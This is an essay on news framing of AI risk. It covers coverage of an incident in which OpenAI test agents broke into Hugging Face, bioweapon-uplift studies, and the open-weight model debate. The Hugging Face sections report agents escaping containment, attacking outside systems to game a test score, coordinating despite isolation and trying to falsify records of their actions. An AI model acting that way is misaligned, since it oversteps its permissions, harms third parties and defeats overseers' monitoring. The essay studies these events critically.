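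The popular wording has since appeared in the OECD's incident monitor, in an AI-written entry titled *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026). The entry dates the "rogue OpenAI system" escaping containment to 22 July, nine days after the attack and one day after OpenAI announced its part in it.

### Who is the subject of the verb?

In a news story, the subject of the main verb seems to be the party that acted. Reporters covering the Hugging Face breach could choose from several parties. Besides the outlets already named, NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* made OpenAI the subject, as did Barry (2026) in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, written for the research group Epoch AI. A month later, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) did the same.

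| Who acts | Wording | Source | Responsibility suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | "ran amok during a security test" | Scientific American | The machine's; the company is a keeper whose animal got out |
| The company, by speaking | "OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models" | NPR | Disputed; the company may be making excuses |
| The company, by hacking | "OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face" | Barry | The company's, but without intent |
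| The company, by knowing | "OpenAI saw warning signs" | Axios | The company's, for failing to act |
| Nobody | "a security test gone wrong" | ITPro | Open |

A single sentence can present an incident as both misbehaviour by the AI and a failure by the company to control it. The BBC, for example, wrote in its lead that the models "went rogue" after OpenAI "lost control of them".

Johannes Klingebiel, a German media researcher, objected to the word "rogue" within days. He argued in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that it shifts the blame from a company that botched an experiment to the model. He expected reporters on deadline to repeat it because it makes a good story. Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, reports that many observers took OpenAI's phrase "unprecedented cyber incident" the same way.

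The grammar of OpenAI's July statement partly supports Klingebiel's complaint, although OpenAI never used the word he objected to. The models are the subjects of active verbs ("identified", "exploited", "inferred" and "searched"), while the safeguards "were intentionally not enabled", with no mention of who left them off. The heading describes the two companies as partnering to address an incident, with no mention of who caused it. But OpenAI did write "we" when explaining that it runs this test without its usual filters, so a careful reader could tell that OpenAI had made that decision.

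The choice of subject matters in law as well. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil, a legal scholar at the University of Houston, points out that if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a company exercise, OpenAI would be liable no matter how carefully it had trained that employee. An AI model is not an employee, so Hugging Face would have to prove that people at OpenAI were negligent, which Weil thinks would be difficult.

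Weil then asks what would happen if the law did treat the model like an employee, using a nightclub bouncer as an example. The club pays if the bouncer breaks a customer's arm while working the door too roughly, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Calling the models "rogue" likens them to the bouncer who left his post. Weil thinks the facts fit the first case better, since the models were pursuing the high test score that OpenAI had asked for.

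Describing an attack as something the model did doesn't necessarily excuse the company, though. Weil wants AI developers to face rules like those for keepers of wild animals, who must pay for the damage even if they were careful. Under such a rule, showing that the model caused the damage would be enough to hold its developer liable.

### What the August reports support

On 26 August OpenAI published its own findings. The same day, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a separate report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later joined the attack.

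"Rogue" is a fair description of the agents in that they did something nobody had asked for, and some of them carried on after recognising that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. The word fits less well if it implies hostile aims. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune (2026), said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored, and were less interested in stealing answers. July's headlines were therefore right that the agents cheated, but probably wrong that their main aim was to steal answers. The agents' behaviour still wasn't innocent, because they also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions.

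*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes available precautions that the company did not use, which undercuts perhaps the most alarming interpretation of the breach, that nobody could have stopped the models. OpenAI estimated, with hindsight, that the settings it uses for ChatGPT can cut a model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also estimated that its monitoring system, which was not running on this test, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". That is true of the attack on Hugging Face, though people had directed the models to practise hacking.

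Commentary that frames the attack as negligence focuses on the weeks before it. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) assembled a timeline from OpenAI's disclosures. A team noticed forbidden internet access on 26 May. An alert followed on 27 June, and staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed the test on 7 July. Agents attacked Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July, and OpenAI found the last copy of the model still running on 29 July, 64 days after the first sign. Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to start from these decisions because, they argue, an inquiry into why the model misbehaved "risk[s] building the company's defense for it".

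Their timeline makes OpenAI look worse by mistakenly linking the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to the June alert. Wijk and colleagues date that traffic to 8–13 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the system and wiped an earlier message board. The staff who let the June test continue could not have seen these messages. OpenAI also says that the leaders who handled the July alert didn't understand what the agents were doing. The main criticism still holds, because OpenAI conceded that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

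Calling the incident a "misconfigured test" is a milder accusation. TechCrunch's security experts thought that OpenAI had set up its isolated environment badly, and a ZDNET article reposted on SoylentNews suggested that it had overlooked a precaution the test's creators apparently take. OpenAI replied that the test gave the models no direct internet access and that the models had exploited a previously unknown flaw. *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace*, a commentary, argues that one blunder can't explain repeated failures to contain the model. The August account supports this, since agents found new ways out within days of the July repairs. Repairs should have fixed a bad setting, and restarting after two alerts was a decision rather than a slip. "Negligence" therefore seems the better everyday description, although no court has ruled on it.

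A journalist can't settle who was to blame by citing the independent report, which did not address that question. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine, and the investigators left the company's own investigation and planned repairs out of their study. Their subject was therefore the models from the start, and nearly everything known about the managers comes from OpenAI. The company could also remove non-public information from the text, although Wijk and colleagues report no undisclosed cuts that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

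After August, coverage focused more on the company, but some of it still focused on the AI. In *OpenAI*, the trade site CyberScoop reported a failure of security as well as of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) still referred to "the rogue AI incident". Six days after its story about missed warnings, Axios returned to describing agents that "swarm and escape" in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), which reported "thousands" of agents on the message board.

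The cause a story blames also doesn't reliably predict the remedy it presents. *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), from the conservative site Townhall, relays a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that blamed the engineers, and uses it to argue against giving government more power over AI. Nguyen and colleagues also blame people at OpenAI, but they want tougher investigations. In Satter's story about a rogue model, a Democratic congressman called for mandatory independent testing and disclosure. Townhall also described the 1,200 agents as "one model run 1,200 times". This is closer to the truth than 1,200 separate AI systems, but it isn't quite right, because Wijk and colleagues name at least two models in the tests.

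### Was it a publicity stunt?

Thickstun called the July announcement "primarily a public-relations story". The AI critic Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, repeated an engineer's remark that the announcement read like marketing and stressed that the usual guardrails were off. He still thought the breach should be a wake-up call and took it as evidence that Mythos was "no fluke". The technology newsletter Platformer, in *A big week for AI denialism*, dismissed the marketing theory as ridiculous because OpenAI had lost control of its models and failed to notice for several days.

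Platformer is surely right that nobody staged the breach. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public before it knew who was responsible, and a publicity stunt would hardly have been worth the inquiries OpenAI now faces from a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. But the description of a real breach can still be self-serving, and OpenAI gained something by calling its models' abilities "state-of-the-art" when it announced its own failure. The word "unprecedented" also needed a qualification that few news leads had room for. Barry notes that expert assessments and published tests had already suggested that frontier models could carry out such an attack.

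Some of those who played down the story left out facts too. Looking back in October in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) blamed the panic on a willingness to accept the industry's account uncritically. He then wrote that the agents had not really been "cheating" or "hacking" and were only following a logical path to an outside server. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' messages, call it an attack throughout. By September, much of the coverage had turned to human extinction, and the French critic Prévost (2026), in *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, called it a journalistic failure that delighted the industry.

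### Did every company get the same treatment?

Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches by their own models, so we can compare how the press covers different companies. If "rogue" describes what a model did, outlets should use it whenever a model leaves its test and enters someone else's computers, whichever company made it. If they use "rogue" for one company and "misconfigured" for another, the choice probably depends more on the announcement or the company's reputation than on what the model did.

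Two reports on Anthropic were calmer than the coverage OpenAI had received nine days earlier. When Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had entered three organisations' systems, the Turkish news agency Anadolu (July 2026) used the headline "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests". The ZDNET article described Anthropic's models as "inadvertently attacking" others. This is weak evidence of a difference, because there are only two reports and Anthropic's news came second, when the surprise had worn off. A proper comparison would follow the same outlets across all four companies and allow for the damage done and who found the breach.

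### The defenders' side

AI companies like to point out that defenders can use the same skills as attackers, because this lets them present a dangerous ability as a reason to buy the product. Anthropic ended its report on GTG-1002 by asking why anyone should keep releasing such models, and answered that the abilities the spies had used are also crucial for defence. It added that its investigators had relied heavily on Claude to analyse the evidence.

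The argument has support beyond the companies' word, though. Hugging Face used AI to investigate and contain the July attack. According to Straight Arrow, it chose a Chinese model that it could run itself because the safety rules on American commercial models kept them from analysing the problem. The attacker's tools had been told not to refuse requests. The programmer Willison (2026) considered this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. OpenAI later brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives approved defenders wider use of its models.

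The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in the Berkman Klein Center's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), arguing that attempts to control these abilities are futile and that policy should turn to defence. His remedy fits neither the rogue-machine frame nor the negligence frame, because it applies whether the next attack comes from a criminal, a government or an unsupervised test. But it does little to stop a company from running the next test carelessly. Marcus is less sure that defenders will have the advantage, because attackers can also use freely available models, after removing their safeguards.

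## How is the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons presented?

Reporters covering AI and biological weapons rarely have an event to start from, whereas stories about AI and hacking usually start from a break-in, even if it happened on a practice network. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star, says that the few dozen biological attacks since 1970 were fairly small and that most experts think a catastrophe remains unlikely. Reporters therefore work from chatbot transcripts, experiments, forecasts and companies' judgements of their own models. None of these shows directly how likely an attack is, so reporters have a lot of freedom in how they present the danger.

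### Four competing frames

In the most familiar frame, a chatbot turns a novice into an expert. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal story from July 2026, reported that some of ChatGPT's answers were simple enough for someone with only high-school biology to follow. Experts judged this by reading the answers, not by watching someone with that background try to use them. In this frame, the problem is how many people could attempt an attack, and the obvious remedy is a chatbot that refuses to answer.

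Other writers start with the consequences and present AI as the possible cause of the next pandemic. In August 2026 scientists reported that they had used an AI model to design viruses that infect bacteria. Axios' headline, *Now AI can create new viruses* (2026), left out the bacteria, though the story mentioned them. The Week's *Scientists unveil first AI-designed virus* repeated the Wall Street Journal's statement that the viruses pose no threat to humans. On UALR Public Radio (2026), Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security praised the research as responsible, but said he could imagine people one day mass-producing viruses that cause a pandemic.

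The AI in that story was a specialised model of genomes, not a chatbot, and a reader who knows only ChatGPT could easily miss the difference. Enikos.gr's *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report of a New York Times analysis from September 2026, clearly distinguishes the two. The Stanford biologist Drew Endy calls the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited, and according to the analysis, more of the danger lies in future models built for biology.

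AI companies prefer to present the danger as something a prudent company finds in its own model and adds safeguards against. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that it had deliberately made the safeguards stricter than ideal and knew they would sometimes block harmless requests. Such an announcement advertises both the model's ability and the company's restraint. The health-industry site HLTH (2026) reported both, describing Anthropic's worry about well-resourced attackers and then, in the next paragraph, a complex gene-therapy task that could support drug development.

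Sceptics reply that the information is already public and that laboratory skill is the real obstacle. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) make this case in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article sponsored by the US State Department. They quote headlines such as Vox's "ChatGPT could make bioterrorism horrifyingly easy" and answer that more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded if biological weapons were that easy to make. Living organisms change and behave unpredictably, so working with them takes long practice. The virologist Gustavo Palacios made a similar point about skill to the New York Times, asking whether a do-it-yourself enthusiast could take a Swiss watch apart and put it back together.

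The sceptics' claim about skill is stronger than their claim that the information is already public. Public information can be scattered and hard to understand, so a chatbot that collects and explains it may still give some uplift. OpenAI said that a doctor in India, whom police accuse of preparing a poison attack, had asked ChatGPT only for information already available online. That may be true, but he might not have found it as quickly without ChatGPT. The claim about skill is a good response to the novice frame but a weak response to concerns about people who already have the skill. Palacios himself was worried about experienced actors using AI.

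### From a classroom to the Senate

The novice frame draws heavily on a one-hour classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes how three groups of three or four people without scientific training questioned several chatbots about causing a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four pathogens already described in the scientific literature and explained in general terms how someone might obtain them. Nobody made anything. The exercise also had no comparison group working without chatbots, so it couldn't measure uplift.

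Soice and colleagues wrote in their abstract that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" once scientists have credibly identified such agents. They admitted only late in the paper that theirs was "not a rigorous set" of experiments and that chatbots "cannot yet" guide non-experts through reliably causing a pandemic, so a reporter who read only the abstract would have missed these caveats.

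Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023) used the pandemic frame in its headline but noted further down that designing a virus on a screen differs from making and releasing one. Business Insider's *AI chatbots helped college students come up with new pandemic pathogens* (2023), which cited Axios, called the pathogens new, although they were well known. The Decoder's *Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses* exaggerated more, since the students had created nothing. It also credited the research to "Cambridge and Harvard Universities", presumably confusing MIT, which is in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with the University of Cambridge. Science|Business told everyone who had lived through COVID-19 to expect "shivers down the spine".

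Lentzos and colleagues trace how the story spread from a news item in the journal *Science* about the exercise, through a "slew of reports", to warnings by the British prime minister and an American executive order later in 2023. It is hard to say how much the coverage contributed, because companies and researchers were lobbying on the same subject at the time.

In July 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that AI systems could fill in some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, "but incompletely and unreliably" (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). Extrapolating from recent progress, he saw a "substantial risk" that, without appropriate safeguards, systems would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years.

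News reports dropped different parts of Amodei's testimony. The Reuters report *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (Bartz, 2023) quoted his claim about AI filling in some steps without the words "incompletely and unreliably". The quotation also differs from the written testimony in other ways, so Amodei may have left those words out when he spoke. The report did include his view that AI was not yet capable of helping to build a biological weapon. Fox News kept the uncertainty, writing that AI "could be just a few years away" from giving attackers this capacity. IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* used the shortest time in the forecast, "as little as two years". The Washington Times (2023) turned the conditional risk into a prediction that new AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons".

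TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) shows how much a headline can change a story's emphasis, because the article itself was the Reuters text. The full headline added that AI "could cause human extinction", but the article mentions extinction only in an opening remark by Senator Richard Blumenthal about the warnings of AI experts in general. TRT World also wrongly identified Amodei as a senator.

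### How "no significant difference" was reported

The sceptics' best evidence came in January 2024 from RAND, an American policy institute. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 12 teams of three played attackers and wrote attack plans, each person working up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models from summer 2023. Experts scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale. Compared with the internet-only teams, those with one model scored 0.12 points higher and those with the other scored 0.56 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced either one.

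The website DailyAI concluded that "ChatGPT isn't going to tell you anything you can't already Google", although it noted that the researchers had not named the models they used. RAND's own newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), told subscribers that existing models "are not capable" of helping. Mouton and colleagues had encouraged this reading by writing in the report that planning such an attack was beyond the models' abilities, though they acknowledged that they had not measured how far beyond.

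Walsh (2024) explained in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists why the result didn't justify so much confidence. A small experiment can detect only a large difference, and the same gap in scores might have been significant with many more participants. A single score may also not show why a plan would fail. Walsh noted that no team, with or without a chatbot, wrote a plan assessors thought likely to succeed. An accurate headline would have reported that a small study found no clear benefit from 2023 chatbots.

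A year later, another RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), argued instead that models could already guide motivated users. It assessed newer models and reasoned from examples of what they could do, whereas Mouton and colleagues had compared teams of people. A journalist can therefore write "RAND found" before either conclusion, and readers won't know that the method changed as well as the models.

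### How "cannot rule out" becomes "can"

In 2025, AI companies began to treat some of their models as a biological weapons risk. Anthropic applied stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to Claude Opus 4 in May. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology. Both companies described the step as a precaution. They had not established that their models could give a novice serious help, but felt unable to rule it out. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, an online reference page, described companies as "triggering their highest safety protocols", which sounds as if they had detected a definite danger.

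Precautionary rules make these labels easy to misread. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards for any model that could seriously help a novice make a weapon. Its tests may show that a model clearly can, clearly can't, or might. If the company treats "might" like "can", two different findings get the same label. The label is easy to report because it comes with a date and a company's name, while the doubt behind it takes a paragraph to explain. A headline writer short of space will shorten "Company treats model as able to help" to "Model can help".

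Replacing "can" with "could" only partly solves the problem, because "could" can express uncertainty, as in "it could rain", or describe an ability, as in "she could swim at four". A reader may therefore take "AI could help terrorists build bioweapons" as a report of something that testers watched an AI do.

Coverage of RAND's study made the same mistake in the reassuring direction, turning "we found no significant difference" into "not capable". In both cases, writers treated an inconclusive result as conclusive, so readers get contradictory news about the same hazard.

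Anthropic's 2026 system cards use two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it can do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. The company called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said it thought Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

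Anthropic itself used the word "can" here, so a headline writer may fairly use it. The headline still needs to attribute the claim to Anthropic, because it was the company's opinion, and to say that it concerned a model without safeguards. The public got Fable 5, a version with safeguards. "Well-resourced" also matters because it describes a funded team or a government laboratory, not the lone novice of earlier coverage.

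Readers may also wonder how a model can significantly help such a team and still fall short of the higher threshold. It could speed up experts' work without being able to replace them. The newsletter *Behold Mythos!* reported that Anthropic believes the model can't substitute for human expertise in developing these weapons, and finds it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use it to develop them. The phrase "treat the model as having" hides this doubt from readers.

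Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty". Outsiders can check only part of this reasoning. MCNAIR, which reviewed the decision, noted that to its knowledge the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May. The period covered by Amodei's forecast to the Senate ended in July 2026, and Anthropic's view that its models have reached CB-1 comes fairly close to confirming the forecast. But that view comes from Amodei's own company, and few people outside it have seen the evidence.

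### One trial and two accurate headlines

The best public test of the argument from skill is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the web alone or the web and leading chatbots. Together, the tasks modelled the work of producing a virus, but participants received no protocols. The people assessing the samples didn't know who had used AI. The main measure, announced in advance, was how many participants completed all three core tasks.

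| Outcome | Chatbots and web | Web only | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (main measure) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | No significant difference (P = 0.759) |
| Completed the most commonly completed core task | 68.8% | 55.3% | Just short of significance (P = 0.059) |
| Success on a typical task, estimated afterwards | – | – | 1.42 times as likely with chatbots (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

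After the trial, Hong and colleagues made the estimate in the last row because so few people had completed the core tasks. They combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. The model gives an 85.5 per cent probability that chatbots help at least a little with a typical task.

An editor could choose either of these headlines:

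- **Beginners with AI chatbots did no better at completing virus-lab work, trial finds**
- **AI chatbots may raise beginners' success at virus-lab tasks by 40 per cent, trial suggests**

Both are accurate, but most people who saw only one of them would come away with the wrong idea. To reconcile them, a reader needs to know several things:

- The headlines measure different things. A chatbot may improve a beginner's chances at a single task without getting more people through the whole sequence.
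- Only nine people completed the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Even if chatbots had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36 per cent of the time.
- The researchers chose the main measure beforehand and calculated the 40 per cent afterwards, which makes the second figure more tentative. Its interval runs from about a quarter fewer successes to more than two and a half times as many.
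- A ratio means little without a starting point. The same model puts the improvement for the whole sequence at 1.32 times. Applied to the web-only group's 6.6 per cent, that gives 8.7 per cent, or about two more successes per hundred beginners.
- The chatbots ran without the safety classifiers that screen dangerous requests, so they may have been more helpful than the versions sold to the public.
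- The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and never asked anyone to join the steps into one project. A real attacker would have to manage both.
- The participants were beginners. The trial says nothing about how much a trained biologist would gain.
- The models dated from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared.

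A reporter who cites the trial as proof that chatbots are harmless is describing models that companies have since replaced several times, and the trial will become more dated each month. But better scores on written tests don't settle the matter either. The New York Times investigation cites a study in which ChatGPT outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory work, which seems to conflict with the trial's completion rate of 5 per cent. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners, unlike experts, often don't know which questions to ask and can't spot a wrong answer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), published the same month as the trial, also studied beginners, but on tasks done at a computer. A story that combined the two under "novice uplift" would lose the distinction between computer tasks and laboratory work, on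 which the sceptics' argument depends.

The trial may also help explain why the novice frame is so persuasive. Over the eight weeks, participants without chatbots became more convinced that chatbots would have helped them, while those with chatbots became less convinced that the chatbots had helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Most readers of news about AI and biological weapons have never worked in a laboratory and are likely to assume, as the group without chatbots did, that a chatbot would help.

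A longer sentence can convey the findings better than either headline. The New York Times, apparently describing this trial, wrote that chatbots can help novices learn certain laboratory skills but aren't particularly helpful for the range of complex tasks needed to make a virus. It added that AI companies had backed the study. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the funders, though Hong and colleagues report that funders had no authority over the design.

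### What a newspaper can't print

Readers can't judge an alarming AI transcript about biological weapons without the details that would make it hazardous to publish. Journalists reporting on hacking can often publish the technical evidence once engineers have repaired the flaw, but nobody can repair people's vulnerability to disease in the same way.

In April 2026, David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test a chatbot, told the New York Times that it had explained how to modify and release a pathogen. He asked the newspaper not to name the pathogen, and a confidentiality agreement kept him from naming the chatbot. Other scientists shared more than a dozen chatbot conversations with the newspaper. The companies replied that these didn't contain enough detail to let someone cause harm, and Google said that the information in some of them was already public.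 Readers can't check the scientists' claims or the companies' replies.

The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts and reported what they thought. One found some of the chatbots' ideas "remarkably creative and realistic", and another thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists. The story also mentioned that one long answer was not entirely accurate, and that the newspaper was suing OpenAI over copyright. This is about as much checking as a newspaper can do without publishing the transcripts, though even experts can't measure uplift from a transcript alone.

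Editors could safely print much of the missing context, including the model's version, the date of the conversation, whether the safeguards were on, how many attempts the answer took, and whether independent experts found it correct. None of these details helps an attacker. Google said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests, so a reader who doesn't know which version a scientist tested can't tell whether the story describes a current danger or one the company has already fixed.

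The retellings lost some of this context. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) kept the attribution to scientists in its headline and the need for expertise in its text. Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* put the companies' denial directly under the headline. Newser's *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'* (2026) ran under the headline "Chatbots Are Quietly Teaching How to Build Bioweapons", which left out the scientists, so readers could easily imagine that the chatbots were teaching terrorists.

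Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack* called the instructions "viable", although nobody had tried them, and acknowledged only near the end that a cataclysmic attack seems highly unlikely. It also presented OpenAI's reply about a single conversation as a reply about expert testing in general. The OECD's incident monitor turned the story into an AI-written entry, *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which reported that chatbots "were found to provide" detailed instructions. Researchers who count such entries may treat a newspaper's account of undisclosed transcripts as an established event.

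In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, had a hedged headline, but its first sentence called the cases "potential plots". A plot requires intent, and Anthropic had said it couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate, because vaccine research can look much like weapons research.

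The physician Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, asked outright whether the company had caught a weapons programme. She stressed that it had blocked the users voluntarily and that no law guards against such use, which frames the story as one about missing regulation. A day later, Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, summarised the difficulty for Axios as not knowing "how some AI systems will act". This places the uncertainty in the machine's behaviour, although the unanswered question in Anthropic's five cases was what the scientists meant to do.

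## How is the release of open-weight models presented?

Unlike biological weapons, open-weight models have many respectable public supporters. Developers choose to release a model's weights and can defend that choice, so news coverage is mostly about the debate over release. Reporters can choose among at least five frames, and in three of them the danger comes from keeping models closed.

### Five frames and who promotes them

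Meta, the model-sharing site Hugging Face and many academics present open release as freedom and shared innovation. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and speakers of a small language can adapt it when no big company will. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) add that scientists need models that stay available to repeat each other's experiments, and companies regularly retire closed ones. They also object that the developer of a closed model alone decides what it may say. The paper's 25 authors include staff of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, though they write frankly about the limits of openness.

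Security officials and many safety researchers describe open-weight release as the irreversible spread of a dangerous tool. Their argument doesn't require most users to be malicious, because one skilled person can strip out the safeguards and pass the result to everyone else. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that waiting keeps both options open, because a developer can't take weights back once they are published. They also expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because anyone can download these models but running and altering them takes expensive hardware and expertise. Their co-authors include staff of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models itself.

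White House officials, think tanks and American companies often present open-weight release as part of a contest with China. On this view, people worldwide will build on whichever good models are free, and if American developers don't supply them, Chinese developers will. This framing supports opposite policies. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants Washington to make open release easier for American firms and not to restrict Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions against AI labs that "cross the line into IP theft", according to The American Conservative's *Zuckerberg Unveils AI Manifesto, Calls for Openness, Swipes at Rivals*.

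Open weights can mean national independence for countries that lead in neither technology nor money. A foreign company can raise its prices, change its model or obey a sanctions order, but a downloaded copy keeps working. In NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Sagar Vishnoi of Future Shift Labs advises countries such as India to build "sovereign AI" instead of copying the leading models. He includes domestic computing power, which simpler versions of this frame leave out. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will do much to reduce a few suppliers' control of computing hardware.

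The last frame presents open release as a check on concentrated corporate power. Zuckerberg makes this case in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He applies the same reasoning to hacking and concludes that universal access would make every system more secure.

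The analogy is weaker for hacking than for lawsuits. Opposing lawyers appear in the same court and follow the same rules, whereas an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw and the defender has to deal with all of them. Zuckerberg replies that defenders will have more computing power and sometimes better models. That seems plausible for a bank or a government, but less so for a small hospital that is slow to update its software.

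### "Open source" or "open weight"?

The term "open source" comes from software, where it means anyone may read, change and share the code. The term carries the good reputation of that software. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024), a paper from the American think tank CSIS, notes that over 96 per cent of civil and military codebases contain open-source software, and that F-16 fighters have run on it. A reporter who calls a model "open source" suggests it belongs to the same tradition.

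Most open-weight models are only partly open source. Tse and colleagues explain that developers usually publish the weights but not the training data or the full method, so outsiders can't rebuild the model or check what went into it. Fortune (2025) reported that many people think Meta's Llama models don't meet the strict definition of open source.

Zuckerberg's essay uses "open source" throughout, and one of its main safety arguments depends on the comparison with software. He writes that open-source systems have proved more secure because more people can find their weaknesses and everyone can easily upgrade. That is a good argument about software, whose users want the repaired version, but a criminal who has a model that helps with break-ins will keep the old version.

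"Open weight" is more exact, but it also slightly favours one side. It draws attention to the weights, which nobody can recall once they are released, and away from the licence, data and documentation, which determine how much freedom users get. General readers also cannot tell from the term that a model's safeguards can be removed. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) treats openness as a matter of degree, depending on which parts a developer releases and on what terms. News stories seldom have room for that, and many use "open weight" and "open source" interchangeably. The first sentence of *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, describes Zuckerberg calling for lower barriers to "open-source" models while Meta releases an "open-weight" one.

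### From Llama to the "Sputnik moment"

In early 2023 Meta offered the first Llama model to approved researchers, and copies soon spread beyond them. Later versions were open to nearly everyone. By 2024 Mark Zuckerberg was calling open source "necessary for a positive AI future". That year California's legislature debated SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. Opponents, including Meta, said the bill would discourage open release because developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

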